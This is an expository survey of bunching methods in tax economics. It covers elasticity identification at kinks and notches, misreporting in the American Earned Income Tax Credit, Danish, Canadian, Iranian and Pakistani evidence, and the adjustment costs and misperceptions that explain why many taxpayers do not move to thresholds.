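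Bertanha and colleagues applied their method to the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American wage subsidy for low earners whose schedule has several kinks. For married self-employed people, Saez's formula gives an elasticity of 0.77, while a conservative limit on the slope gives a lower bound of 0.48. Under one standard formula, the best top tax rate would be 37 per cent with an elasticity of 0.77 and 48 per cent with an elasticity of 0.48.

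Their other approach uses covariates, or observed characteristics of the taxpayers. In the model, a person who stops at the kink has an ability within a known range, and data on people with similar characteristics help indicate where in that range it lies. The problem can then be handled with a censored regression, a standard method for data in which some values are known only to lie within a range. It gives an estimate of 0.55 for the married self-employed. The methods agree much better for the unmarried self-employed. The regression still requires an assumption about the overall shape of the ability distribution, and Bertanha and colleagues say that researchers cannot determine which assumption is correct. They recommend reporting results from all the methods and treating agreement between them as a sign that the assumptions matter little.

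In theory, notches avoid the problem. Bertanha and colleagues prove that the hole above a notch identifies the elasticity whatever the shape of the ability distribution, provided the distribution is continuous. With the fixed charge of $1,000 and an elasticity of 0.25, nobody earns between $50,000 and about $56,300. A different elasticity would move the end of the hole, so a researcher who can see where it ends can calculate the elasticity. But in an earlier version of their paper, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) object that such empty ranges do not appear in real data. People who can't or don't adjust remain in the hole, which hides its edge, and the argument also relies on the standard utility function.

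Goff accepts that the size of the response is only partly knowable, so he estimates only the average response among bunchers and lets it differ from person to person. If the density falls as income rises, as it often does among high earners, the bunchers must have come from an income range at least as wide as their number divided by the density at the threshold. This gives a lower bound on their response but no upper bound.

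To get bounds in both directions, Goff assumes that the logarithm of the share of people below each income, and the logarithm of the share above it, both bend downwards when plotted against income. This rules out very sharp changes in density, and researchers can test it wherever a distribution without the threshold is available. Using published graphs from 27 bunching papers, he found that the assumption usually held. The violations were often small and occurred mainly where people chose something other than an amount of money.

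Another weakness is the assumption that everyone has the same elasticity and that a change in wealth does not affect how much people work. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, tested this assumption on self-employed Norwegians and rejected it. Their bounds let both the elasticity and the wealth effect vary between people. The average compensated elasticity, which measures the response to a tax rate when people are compensated for the lost income, is at most 0.161, and at most 0.073 if wealth has no effect on work. The bounds start from a counterfactual distribution, which they estimated with a method similar to the polynomial one, but the results changed little when they relied on less of that distribution.

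A researcher can avoid extrapolating by using a comparison group that does not face the threshold. Dutz and colleagues list earlier work that used residents of states with different tax laws, workers of different ages, and firms facing different kinks. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) estimates the counterfactual for members of one Chinese health insurance scheme from members of another, to whom the kink does not apply. The method allows the two groups' distributions to differ in level and slope but assumes that any further curvature is the same. It estimates the last buncher's response at 174 yuan, compared with 198 from a third-degree polynomial.

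A change in the tax schedule can also identify the elasticity. If the government raises the threshold from $50,000 to $60,000, people who used to stop at $50,000 can earn what they would have chosen at the lower rate. The researcher can then count how many people choose each of those incomes, which can't be observed with a single kink. Blomquist and colleagues show that two schedules are enough to identify the elasticity if people's preferences stay the same and some people face different rates under the two schedules. Their result uses the whole distribution of incomes and the standard utility function.

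### Questions that do not need an elasticity

Some tax policy questions can be answered using only the number of bunchers. Moore (2022), in *Evaluating Tax Reforms without Elasticities*, shows that the share of taxpayers at a kink is enough to calculate how people's responses affect revenue when the government moves the threshold slightly.

In the invented data, suppose the government lowers the threshold from $50,000 to $49,990. Everyone above it pays the higher rate on ten more dollars, which raises $1 from each. The 995 bunchers lower their incomes to the new threshold and pay 20 per cent tax on $10 less, so the government loses $2 from each, or $1,990 in total. This calculation doesn't require knowing how far the bunchers moved to reach the original threshold.

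About 20 bunchers stop bunching and choose an income between the two thresholds, and about 20 people who earned slightly less than $50,000 move down to the new threshold. Together these changes reduce the loss by only about $10. Moving the threshold by $100 instead would make the loss from the bunchers ten times as large and this correction about a hundred times as large. The correction is therefore negligible for small moves, and Moore proves this for any mixture of smooth, convex preferences, as long as people control their incomes and wealth does not affect their choices.

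The result applies only to small changes in where a bracket starts, so predicting the effect of a new tax rate still requires an elasticity. It also assumes the number of bunchers is known. When the spike is spread out, the researcher has to estimate that number, and Moore finds that allowing for people's errors can change the answer substantially. Anagol and colleagues have developed an estimator for such spread-out spikes.

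The effects of a change far from the existing schedule are harder to predict. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf studied Medicare's drug insurance for older Americans, in which spending bunches at the point where patients must start paying more themselves. Several economic models reproduced this bunching but gave very different predictions of what people would spend under another insurance contract.

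Researchers also use bunching to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome. *Identification of Causal Effects with a Bunching Design* (2025) develops a way to do this from how people bunch in the amount of treatment they receive.

### Did the threshold cause the spike?

All these methods assume that the threshold causes the spike. Blomquist and colleagues agree that a spike at a kink proves the elasticity is above zero if incomes would have been smooth without the kink. But employers like to offer round salaries, so incomes might spike at $50,000 even with no tax.

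A placebo test looks for a spike among people to whom the threshold does not apply. In Denmark in the 1990s, for example, workers who made the maximum tax-deductible pension contribution, about 33,000 kroner, did not start paying the top income tax until their wages were about 33,000 kroner above the official threshold. Wages bunched at that higher point among workers with large deductions, but not among workers with smaller deductions, whose tax rate did not change there.

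A spike in the placebo group is harder to interpret. Danish teachers with large deductions bunched at the official threshold almost exactly as other teachers did, although the threshold did not affect their tax. Unions and employers negotiate salaries for all teachers at once, and most teachers did face the tax there, so the threshold shaped the salaries offered to both groups. A researcher who subtracted the placebo group's spike as background would have removed part of the response to the tax.

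A threshold that moves provides a stronger test of whether people are responding to the tax. Between 1997 and 2001, the income at which the Danish top tax began rose faster than prices, and the spike in wage earners' incomes moved with it. By 2001, there was no spike at the old threshold adjusted for inflation or for average wage growth. A fixed preference for round salaries or a permanent clump of people with a particular ability can't explain this. To produce this pattern without any response to the tax, the clump would have to shift every year by the same amount as the threshold.

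The moving spike therefore shows that the tax changed how much some Danes earned, whatever the distribution of incomes would have been without it. Estimating how strongly they responded still requires an assumption about the people who would have earned just above the threshold.

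## Which taxpayers bunch at income thresholds

Most kinks in income tax schedules produce no visible bunching in the distribution of incomes. Saez looked for bunching in American tax returns from 1979 to 1994, using samples of about 100,000 returns a year, and found it clearly at only one kink, the income at which people begin to owe federal income tax. The rate there jumped from zero to between 11 and 15 per cent, depending on the year. Even there, incomes formed a hump rather than an exact spike, and Saez concluded that hardly anyone controls their taxable income perfectly.

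### Tax brackets in the United States

After the Tax Reform Act of 1986, the schedule had essentially two kinks, one where tax began and one where the rate rose from 15 to 28 per cent. Each cut the share of an extra dollar that people kept by about 15 per cent, but Saez found no bunching at the second in either 1988 or 1994. Bunching at the first grew between those years, so people were adjusting to the new schedule there but not at the second.

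Data from before 1986 gave similar results. Nearly 100,000 observations of married couples around a kink at $45,800 showed no bunching. Saez found slight bunching where the rate for single people rose from 55 to 63 per cent, but none at any other high bracket. These older results are weaker evidence, because inflation of about 10 per cent a year shifted the real value of the thresholds until 1981. Taxpayers whose income had risen sharply could also use a special averaging schedule, which put the threshold at a different income for each of them. Neither problem affected the kink at 28 per cent.

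Taxpayers may respond somewhat to a threshold even if their incomes show no hump there. Saez simulated people who earn about $40,000 and cannot predict their income exactly. When the random part of their income had a standard deviation of up to $5,000, a hump remained visible unless the elasticity was below about 0.2 to 0.3. The data therefore rule out large elasticities among middle earners, but not small ones.

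Saez suggests that low earners respond more because they change jobs more often, which gives them more chances to find hours that suit them. Higher earners may also work hard now to win promotion later, so this year's tax rate matters less to them. Earlier studies had found bunching among older Americans who worked while drawing Social Security. However, Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025) find that many of them stop on the wrong side of the kink, as if they mistook it for a notch.

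Saez also found more bunching among itemizers, taxpayers who list deductions such as medical expenses instead of taking a standard amount. Itemizers had a sharper hump at the first kink, and married itemizers bunched somewhat at the second, where non-itemizers did not. An itemizer can lower taxable income by claiming another deduction, without working less.

### The Earned Income Tax Credit

The 2010 published version of Saez's paper also examines the kinks of the Earned Income Tax Credit. In 2010, a single parent with one child received 34 cents for each dollar earned until the credit reached its maximum of $3,050, at earnings of about $8,970. The credit stayed level over a range of higher earnings, then fell by about 16 cents per additional dollar and ran out at $35,535. Saez found clear bunching where the credit reaches its maximum, but only among the self-employed. The only other kink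 where he found bunching was the point where income tax begins.

He shows that a simple model of tax evasion can account for this. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which can detect an employee who misstates them. Most self-employment income is not reported by anyone else. Suppose a self-employed cleaner with one child earned $6,000 in 2010. Reporting $8,970 instead would raise the credit by about $1,010, less the payroll tax on the invented income. A cleaner who earned $12,000 already receives the maximum credit, but can save payroll tax by reporting $8,970. Both cleaners have a reason to report $8,970, and can do so without changing how much they work.

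Audits support this explanation. *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012) reports that less than half of the spike remained after auditors corrected a sample of 2001 returns. Random audits have found that more than 80 per cent of small informal businesses misreport their income, while over 98 per cent of wage income is reported correctly. The remaining spike may reflect real changes in work, evasion that the auditors missed, or both.

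### Differences between neighbourhoods

Chetty and colleagues also studied where the bunchers live, using returns from 1996 to 2009 for about 78 million people across 899 postcode areas. For each area, they calculated the share of credit claimants with children who had self-employment income and reported total earnings within $500 of the first kink. In 2008 this share was 2.4 per cent nationally, 6.5 per cent in Chicago and 0.6 per cent in Rapid City, South Dakota. It was 6.6 per cent in the Rio Grande Valley in Texas, but only 2.5 per cent in Corpus Christi, 150 miles away. The national share almost tripled between 1996 and 2009 as bunching spread from a few places such as southern Texas, New York City and Miami.

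Chetty and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to knowledge of the credit's schedule, and their best evidence comes from people who moved between areas. People who moved from an average area to one in the top tenth for bunching became 1.9 percentage points more likely to bunch within a year, which closed about half the gap between the two areas. Similar people who moved to the bottom tenth became only 0.4 points less likely to bunch, and people who left high-bunching areas kept receiving larger credits. This is what one would expect if people learn the schedule from their neighbours and remember it after they leave. If local attitudes to cheating explained the differences, leaving a high-bunching area should undo the effect of moving there.

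Bunching was also more common where many people claimed the credit, where professional tax preparers were available and where people searched Google more often for tax terms. Differences in local tax compliance explained little of the variation. When parents in low-bunching areas had their first child, they became eligible for a much larger credit, but the distribution of self-employment income they reported hardly changed.

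The share of people at the kink is an imperfect measure of knowledge because, in the model that Chetty and colleagues use, it equals the proportion who know the schedule multiplied by the proportion willing to misreport. A town of well-informed but honest people would therefore look uninformed. Bunching also depends on the size of the credit. Buhlmann, Elsner and Peichl (2018), in *Tax Refunds and Income Manipulation*, found that raising the top-ups that some states add to the federal credit increased bunching among the self-employed.

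Wages show no spike at the kink, but Chetty and colleagues used differences in bunching between areas to find a response among employees as well. Parents' wages in high-bunching and low-bunching areas followed similar paths before the birth of a first child. After the birth, wages in high-bunching areas became more concentrated in the range that brings the maximum credit. The birth of a third child, which brought no extra credit in those years, did not produce this difference.

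Employers had reported these wages, so the change almost certainly reflects real earnings. Chetty and colleagues estimate that such responses raised total credits by about 5 per cent, and that three-quarters of the increase came from people who changed how much they earned rather than whether they worked. Employees can rarely set their earnings to the dollar, so their response is spread over thousands of dollars of income and bunching estimates don't capture it.

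### Which kinks attract bunchers

Mortenson and Whitten (2020), in *Bunching to Maximize Tax Credits*, used a panel of 258 million American returns from 1996 to 2014 and found bunching at seven kinks. Nearly all of it occurred at kinks that maximize a tax credit. The number of bunchers rose from 134,300 in 1996 to 866,600 in 2014, and about two-thirds of them reported the income that gives the largest possible refund. The kink that gives the largest refund can change from year to year, and some taxpayers bunched at it in consecutive years even when it had moved. These taxpayers seem to have been looking for the largest refund rather than reacting to each change in the marginal rate.

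The size of the kinks does not explain well where taxpayers bunch. In an online appendix, Mortenson and Whitten list the kinks that a single parent with two children faced in 2014. The share of an extra dollar that the parent kept fell by 14.0 per cent at $16,333, the point of the largest refund, and by 12.9 per cent at $71,250, where the tax rate rose from 15 to 25 per cent. The appendix reports weak bunching at two bracket boundaries, among childless self-employed people where the tax schedule begins and among married people filing separately at one higher boundary.

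The appendix also covers the most responsive group, single self-employed parents with one child. Of those who reported earnings within $1,500 of the credit's first kink in 2003, an estimated 41 per cent were there because of the kink. The estimate ranged from 33 to 51 per cent with other window widths and other curves for the distribution of earnings without the kink.

Even so, a count of bunchers captures only a small part of the misreporting. *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas, 2025) examines why American tax data show a rise in self-employment that surveys do not. The rise after 2005 came mainly from self-reported earnings in the income range where the earned income tax credit grows with each dollar, not from payments that firms reported making to contract workers.

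Garin and colleagues studied first births around the end of the year to separate changes in reporting from changes in work. A child born in late December counts towards that year's credit, unlike one born in early January, but both sets of parents have already done the year's work by then. Parents with a reason to report more income were more likely to report self-employment, while payments reported by firms did not change. Garin and colleagues also found that only a small minority of this extra reporting was at kinks. Many people seem to add some income without calculating the best amount, which raises their refund but does not add to the spike at a kink.

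### Danish wage earners and their employers

Danish employees bunch visibly at the threshold for the top income tax. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2009) uses tax records for the whole population from 1994 to 2001 to show a spike in the income distribution that moved with this threshold in the 1990s. In 2000 the top tax began at 267,600 kroner, about $45,000, and reduced the share of an extra krone that a worker kept by about a third. At a lower threshold of 164,300 kroner, where a "middle" tax began, the share fell by 11 per cent.

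The table gives each excess mass as the width of an income band. A value of 810 kroner means the spike contained as many extra people as would normally fall within a band 810 kroner wide.

| Group | Threshold | Excess mass, in kroner of income |
|---|---|---|
| All wage earners | Top tax | 810 |
| Married women | Top tax | 1,790 |
| Single men | Top tax | 250 |
| Teachers | Top tax | 3,540 |
| Military | Top tax | None detectable |
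| Self-employed | Top tax | 18,400 |
| All wage earners | Middle tax | 60 |

In the frictionless model, the width is roughly how far the last buncher moved their income. For wage earners as a whole, it is about $135 a year, which implies an elasticity of only about 0.01, compared with 0.23 for the self-employed.

The spike at the middle tax threshold was smaller than theory predicts, even allowing for the weaker kink there. The elasticity measured at the top tax would have produced an excess mass of about 160 kroner at the middle threshold, but the Danish study found 60, and that estimate shrank towards zero as the fitted curve became more flexible. To check whether this reflected a difference between richer and poorer workers, Chetty and colleagues followed people whose incomes were near the top threshold in one year and near the middle one two years later. The same people had an excess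 mass of 540 kroner at the top threshold and 60 at the middle one.

Chetty and colleagues' explanation is that changing jobs is difficult, and a small kink is not worth the trouble. Even at the top threshold, a worker who ignored the kink would lose less than 2 per cent of consumption. Bunching therefore understates how much people would respond if they could change jobs easily. Using a model of job search, and assuming that these frictions cost people no more than 5 per cent of consumption a year, they calculate that the true elasticity is at least 0.34. The exact figure depends on how the model represents job search, but it is more than thirty times the elasticity implied by the spike.

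Employers and unions also create bunching, and the Danish teachers' salaries are one example of a wider pattern. Chetty and colleagues identified the most common wage in each large occupation in each year. It was within 2,000 kroner of the top threshold in 20 cases, but in the equally wide band from 2,000 to 6,000 kroner above the threshold in only 6. When the threshold moved, workers near it tended to receive pay changes of the same size as the move, including workers with large deductions who had no tax reason to be there.

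Occupation also accounts for part of the difference in bunching between men and women. The excess mass was 1,370 kroner for women and 460 for men. When Chetty and colleagues reweighted the men to match the occupations in which women worked, the figure for men rose to 850. For the pile-up prediction, this means the height of a spike is a poor guide to how many people chose to be there, since a single salary agreement can place thousands of workers at a threshold.

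Misreporting by employees explains little of the Danish spike. The spike was almost as large, at 680 kroner, in the wages that employers reported, and audits have found virtually no tax evasion on Danish wages. Shifting pay into pension contributions explains less than 15 per cent of the bunching. The records do not include hours of work, so workers at the threshold may have worked less or taken part of their compensation in other forms, such as longer holidays or better offices.

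A Danish audit study by Kleven and colleagues attributed about 40 per cent of self-employed people's bunching at the top tax threshold to evasion. Other work on the same records found that the self-employed also stayed below the threshold by moving profits between years, a practice Danish law partly allows.

### Companies in Canada and Iran

Canada taxes small businesses at a reduced rate up to a threshold of taxable income, which the government raised in steps from $200,000 to $500,000 between 2001 and 2019. Small businesses bunch at this threshold. *Investment Responses to a Corporate Tax Kink* (2025), a Statistics Canada study of all their returns over that period, shows that they do this by spending more, which lowers their taxable income. Companies at the threshold report unusually high operating costs and buy more vehicles and machinery than companies slightly above or below it. From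 2009 to 2019, companies that spent unusually large amounts on vehicles made up about half of the bunchers. Investment in intangible assets fell at the threshold.

Some of this bunching reflects real spending, such as a truck bought to reduce taxable income. But a company may only have moved the purchase forward from January to December, or it may have claimed private expenses as business costs. The mix of real and accounting changes also varies between countries. The Canadian study cites an estimate by Coles and colleagues that accounting changes make up 67 per cent of American companies' response to corporate tax.

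Cortés Orihuela and Gutiérrez Cubillos (2026) studied a 2006 Canadian reform that created two kinks, one in the tax on company profits and one in the tax on dividends. They estimate that cutting the dividend tax changes reported company income about 40 per cent as much as cutting the corporate tax. They also find that owners change the timing of dividends or relabel them as capital gains or wages. Relabelling is a form of displacement, since the owner keeps the money but moves it to a category that is taxed differently.

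Iranian companies have bunched by reporting more income. Since 2014, the government has cut a company's 25 per cent tax rate by one percentage point for each 10 per cent rise in its taxable income over the previous year, up to five points. *Rewarding Nominal Growth*, by Dashtimanesh and Vesal (2025), studies how companies responded, using all Iranian corporate tax returns from 2013 to 2022.

Suppose a company had a taxable income of 100 last year and 145 this year. Its income grew by 45 per cent, so it pays 21 per cent of 145, which is 30.45. If it reports 150 instead, its growth reaches 50 per cent and it pays 20 per cent of 150, which is 30. Any company whose income grew by between about 43 and 50 per cent can pay less tax by reporting growth of 50 per cent. Reporting a larger figure takes almost no effort, unlike working more, so the range just below this notch is a dominated region.

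Dashtimanesh and Vesal find a pronounced spike at exactly 50 per cent growth in 2020 and 2021, which was absent in 2014 and 2015, and smaller spikes at 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Inflation of 9 to 46 per cent a year helped companies reach these figures without real growth. Companies that had paid the previous year's tax, a condition for receiving the cut, bunched more than those that had not.

Value-added tax returns provide a check on reported income growth, because separate auditors usually handled income tax and value-added tax, so a company could report inconsistent figures. Companies that applied for the cut and bunched at 50 per cent had value-added growth about 11 percentage points lower than companies that reported similar income growth but did not apply. Companies that applied also classified less of their income as tax-exempt, which raised their taxable income without any change in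 their business.

Some of the growth may have been real. Employment and value added rose after companies first applied and stayed higher, with no difference in trend beforehand. But a company is most likely to apply in a year when it is expanding, so this does not prove that the tax cut caused the rise.

Knowledge of the scheme seems to have spread within business groups, much as knowledge of the American credit did within neighbourhoods. Dashtimanesh and Vesal matched 2,562 pairs of parent companies and subsidiaries. When a subsidiary applied for the full cut and bunched at 50 per cent, the probability that its parent also bunched rose by 26 percentage points. A good year for the whole group is unlikely to bring both companies to income growth of exactly 50 per cent.

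## Why many people who would gain do not move

The spike at a threshold consists of people who moved there, so it does not show how many others had the same reason to move and stayed where they were. At a kink, researchers cannot easily count the people who stayed, because an income just above the threshold may be someone's best choice. They can count them at a notch where the tax bill jumps, because anyone in the dominated region just above it could take home more money by working less. Kleven and Waseem did this with Pakistani tax returns and found that at least half of the people who could have gained this way had not moved.

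### Notches in the Pakistani income tax

In the years studied, Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate set by their income bracket. The rate rose from 0 to 25 per cent over 13 thresholds for self-employed people, and from 0 to 20 per cent over 20 thresholds for wage earners. An income exactly at a threshold was taxed at the lower rate. At 500,000 rupees, then worth about $6,000 to $8,000, one more rupee of income added 12,500 rupees to a self-employed person's tax and 5,000 to a wage earner's.

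The 2012 version of the study uses every personal income tax return filed for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013), extended the data to 2009 in a chapter written with Kleven, which has the same title as the published article, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*. The filers differ from most Pakistanis. The tax exempts farm income and roughly the lowest-earning 80 per cent of the population, and more than 99 per cent of filers are men.

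Incomes bunched just below every threshold, and fewer people than expected had incomes just above. Some bunching would occur without the tax, because the thresholds are round numbers and about 60 per cent of self-employed filers reported incomes in whole thousands. There is a spike at 250,000 rupees, for example, where the schedule has no threshold. Kleven and Waseem therefore ran one analysis that left out everyone who reported a whole number of thousands. In another, they included all filers and used the spikes at other round numbers to estimate how many people would have reported each threshold amount anyway. Both methods gave similar results.

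### Counting the people who stay

Kleven and Waseem calculate the share of people who stay in the dominated region by dividing the number observed there by the number expected from the fitted curve. At 300,000 rupees, the tax rate for self-employed people rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent, so their tax jumps by 7,500 rupees and the dominated region extends to about 308,100 rupees. The number of self-employed people observed in that region was 68 per cent of the number expected.

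Suppose that 68 per cent of people also fail to respond in the rest of the range from which people move to the threshold. The spike then contains only 32 per cent of the people who would be in it without optimization frictions, which are anything that stops people from moving to the option that suits them best. Dividing the observed excess mass by 0.32 gives the size of the spike without these frictions. The table shows this calculation for self-employed people, using the shares and elasticities in the thesis.

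| Threshold, in rupees | Jump in tax | Share who stay in the dominated region | Spike without frictions, as a multiple of the observed spike | Elasticity, low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 53% | 2.1 | 0.28 and 1.02 |
| 300,000 | 7,500 | 68% | 3.1 | 0.11 and 0.19 |
| 400,000 | 10,000 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.07 and 0.17 |
| 500,000 | 12,500 | 51% | 2.0 | 0.06 and 0.08 |
| 600,000 | 15,000 | 86% | 7.2 | 0.03 and 0.04 |

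Among wage earners, 87 to 91 per cent stayed in the dominated region at the four thresholds for which the thesis gives estimates, so their spikes would be about ten times as large without frictions. The 2012 version gives similar figures, about 90 per cent for wage earners and 50 to 80 per cent for the self-employed. After correction for frictions, the spikes for self-employed people at the upper thresholds were almost the same size, so the differences between the observed spikes came mostly from how many people did not move.

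The correction probably understates the effect of frictions. A person far above the threshold gains less by moving down to it than a person just above it, so a smaller obstacle can stop them. The share who stay should therefore be higher outside the dominated region than inside it. For a higher estimate, Kleven and Waseem find the income at which the observed counts return to the fitted curve and assume that everyone below that income would have moved if they could. The result is the response of the most responsive people, so it probably overstates the average response.

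Some people might have a good reason to stay in the dominated region, such as earning more this year to win promotion later. Kleven and Waseem tested this by looking only at the lower half of the region, where moving to the threshold would barely reduce future pay. The share who stayed was nearly the same as in the whole region, 68 per cent at the 300,000 threshold, so career plans explain little of why people stay.

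At that threshold, the low estimate implies that the last buncher would cut their income by 27,500 rupees, or about 8 per cent, if nothing held them back. This gives an elasticity of only 0.11, because the notch puts an implicit tax rate of about 35 per cent on the extra income. The 2012 version puts most elasticities for the self-employed between about 0.1 and 0.3, and the thesis puts them somewhat lower. For wage earners they are generally around 0.05 or less. Without a correction for frictions, the elasticities for both groups are close to zero.

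Kleven and Waseem found these small values surprising, because tax enforcement in Pakistan is weak and self-employed people can easily misreport. They suggest that weak enforcement can lead to a lot of evasion without making evasion sensitive to the tax rate. A shopkeeper who hides half his income when the rate is 5 per cent may still hide half when it is 7.5 per cent. The people who file returns may also be unusually honest or closely monitored.

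### When the notches disappeared

In 2008 the government raised the thresholds for wage earners and let them pay the smaller of two amounts. They could pay the higher rate on their whole income, as before, or pay tax on the threshold income at the lower rate plus 20 to 60 per cent of anything above it. For someone who chose the smaller amount, each notch became a kink where the rate on extra income jumped, followed by a second kink where it fell again.

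The bunching disappeared at all but one of the old notches that Kleven and Waseem examined, which is strong evidence that the notches had caused it. A very small spike remained at 500,000 rupees, below which many wage earners did not have to file a return. The new kinks produced little or no bunching, even though the tax rate on additional income rose steeply there.

The new system was also hard to understand. About 20 per cent of wage earners who should have used the second calculation used the first, which gave a higher tax. The slight bunching at the new kinks appeared only on the lower side, as though some people still believed that their total tax bill jumped there.

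Another notch in the Pakistani system depended on the share of a person's income that came from self-employment. If that share was at least half, the government taxed all of their income under the self-employed schedule, which raised the rate by an average of 6 percentage points. Many people reported a share just below 50 per cent, and far fewer than expected reported one just above it. Others seem to have gone well below 50 per cent, since the hole above the threshold was larger than the spike just below it. In the thesis, the most responsive people cut their self-employment share by about 37 percentage points.

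A spike also appeared at exactly 50 per cent, where the higher tax already applied. Some of these people may have entered the same amount in both boxes because they did not know how their income was split. Others may have aimed for the threshold without realising that, unlike the income thresholds, it was on the high-tax side.

### Choosing among scattered opportunities

Kleven and Waseem treat people as either able to set their income precisely or unable to change it. In the model of Anagol and colleagues, everyone tries to choose the best income but can choose only among scattered opportunities, such as particular jobs, shifts or deductions. The average distance between opportunities is the model's measure of friction, which they call lumpiness. Writing λ for the average number of opportunities per dollar of income, the lumpiness is 1/λ. The probability, per dollar, that a person ends up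 at income z is

g(z) = λ × exp(−λW)

where W is the total width of the range of incomes that the person would prefer to z. The first factor is the chance that there is an opportunity at z, and the second is the chance that there is none in the preferred range.

Some people's best income is exactly at the kink, $50,000. If missing it by the same amount on either side is equally bad, they will choose an income $500 away only when they have no opportunity in the $1,000 range centred on the kink. If opportunities are $1,000 apart on average, people are about 37 per cent as likely to end up $500 from the kink as at it, and about 14 per cent as likely to end up $1,000 from it. Their incomes therefore form a tent shape, with a sharp peak at the kink and sloping sides. If each person had only one opportunity, drawn evenly from a range around the kink, the spike would have a flat top instead. With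 three to five opportunities per person, the simulated shape is very close to the tent.

At a notch, the excess people spread out below the threshold while the number just above it drops. Some people remain in the dominated region because they have no better opportunity. In the earlier example with the notch at $50,000, the best income for a worker with an ability of 54,000 is $50,000. If the only choices are $44,000 and $50,500, that worker prefers $50,500, even after counting the extra effort. In this model, people in the dominated region understand the tax and choose the best option they have.

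This model does not fit the Pakistani data well. The spikes are very sharp, even for wage earners, about 90 per cent of whom stay in the dominated region. If opportunities were far enough apart to keep so many people in that region, the spikes should be spread out too. The data better fit a population in which a few people can set their income almost exactly and most do not change it at all.

When opportunities are scattered, some bunchers end up outside the window that the researcher sets aside, which raises the polynomial method's fitted curve and makes the excess mass look smaller. In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, the method underestimated the elasticity by up to 50 per cent. Its 95 per cent confidence interval missed the true value more than 90 per cent of the time. They generated the data from their own kind of model, so the simulations show how large the error can be if that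 model is right, but not how often real data behave this way.

Anagol and colleagues applied their estimator to South African tax records. For small businesses, it gave elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks and above 1 at the lowest, about twice as large as those from the usual method. The spikes were significantly narrower for businesses that paid a tax practitioner, which suggests that these businesses hit their target income more precisely. The usual method gives similar elasticities for businesses with and without a practitioner because it uses the size of the spike but not its width. Owners who choose to pay a practitioner may also keep better records, so the comparison does not prove that professional advice made the spikes narrower.

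At the lowest South African kink, where the tax rate rises from zero, the spike was lopsided. Incomes piled up below the kink and dropped sharply just above it, as they would at a notch. Owners may have wanted to avoid the trouble of making a tax payment, or may have thought the positive rate would apply to all their income. The pattern was weaker among firms with tax practitioners. The estimator uses the shape of the spike, so it can measure how large a notch people act as if they face. In a newer version of the paper, Anagol and colleagues also use the estimator to study the costs of complying with South African value-added tax.

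### The cost of changing

The Danish evidence suggested that a small kink is not worth the trouble of changing jobs. In the earlier examples, people gain at most about $83 a year by moving to the $50,000 kink, while those who would otherwise earn just over the $50,000 notch gain about $1,000 by moving to it. If changing income costs $280 in time and trouble, nobody moves to the kink, but many people still move to the notch.

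The $280 figure comes from *Earnings Adjustment Frictions* (Gelber, Jones and Sacks, 2013), which studied older Americans subject to the Social Security earnings test. The test withholds part of a working person's retirement benefits if they earn more than an exempt amount. Until 1989, people aged 66 to 69 lost 50 cents of benefits for each dollar above that amount, and from 1990 they lost 33 cents. The test stopped applying at 70. In a 1 per cent sample of Social Security records from 1983 to 1999, people continued to bunch at the exempt amount after the test no longer applied to them. Most of those who moved away did so within three years.

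This delay makes it possible to separate the cost of changing from the elasticity. A small spike at a new kink could mean that people respond weakly to tax rates or that changing is expensive. When the kink shrinks or disappears, people leave the spike only if they would gain more than it costs them to move. Comparing the spikes before and after the kink changes therefore gives two equations for the two unknowns. For the 1990 change, the estimated elasticity is 0.35. Assuming that changing costs nothing raises the estimate to 0.58, because the method then counts people who have not yet left as people who still want to be there.

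Everyone in the original spike had already managed to adjust their earnings once, so they may find it easier to adjust than people who never reached the threshold.

*Bunching and Adjustment Costs* (Mavrokonstantis and Seibold, 2022) uses tax reforms in Cyprus to follow bunching as it formed and disappeared at the same income. In 2004 the government moved the threshold for income tax to 10,000 Cypriot pounds, where the rate rose from zero to 20 per cent. That year, there were 104 per cent more wage earners at the kink than expected without it. This rose to 116 per cent in 2005 and 178 per cent in 2006. The government moved the threshold again in 2007, but the excess at the old one took two years to disappear.

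Mavrokonstantis and Seibold estimate that moving to a kink cost wage earners between 93 and 238 euros, and that leaving one cost at most 74 euros. Reaching a kink requires a job or a set of hours that pays one specific amount, whereas leaving allows many different incomes. Frictions held back up to 67 per cent of wage earners in the first year after a reform, but they held back almost none by the third year. For self-employed people, the estimated cost was 12 to 38 euros.

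These costs may differ greatly between countries. Mavrokonstantis and Seibold cite a study of Chinese taxpayers by He and colleagues that estimates a cost of about 19 US cents.

### Mistaking a kink for a notch

People can also misunderstand a threshold and still move to it. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025) returned to the earnings test in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, using tax records for all Americans born between 1939 and 1954 who had a Social Security number. They looked at people below the normal retirement age, for whom the rules reward earning slightly more than the exempt amount because the government later makes up for withheld benefits by permanently raising the monthly payment.

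In 2019, the Social Security earnings test exempted the first $17,640 of earnings for people under 66. Someone who earned one dollar more lost 50 cents of benefits that year, but their monthly payment later rose by five-ninths of one per cent, or about $5.50 on a $1,000 benefit. A well-informed person who wanted to stop near the threshold would therefore stop just above it, but nearly all the bunching was just below.

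A spike can look heavier on its lower side even when everyone understands the rules, if the income distribution slopes downwards. But Gelber and colleagues found the same pattern at ages when the distribution was almost flat, and the pattern was much weaker in a simulation of rational workers. People who had earned well above the exempt amount before the earnings test applied to them also cut their earnings to below it, whereas rational workers reducing a higher income would tend to stop above it.

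Gelber and colleagues favour an explanation called "spotlighting", in which people assume that the rate on their next dollar applies to every dollar they earn. A worker who made this mistake would think that earning $17,641 meant losing half of it, about $8,800, instead of 50 cents. Such a large perceived loss might also lead some people to stop working. Gelber and colleagues found that the share of people in work did drop abruptly among those who would have wanted to earn just above the exempt amount. The drop was small, so probably only a small share of people both made this mistake and were unable to lower their earnings.

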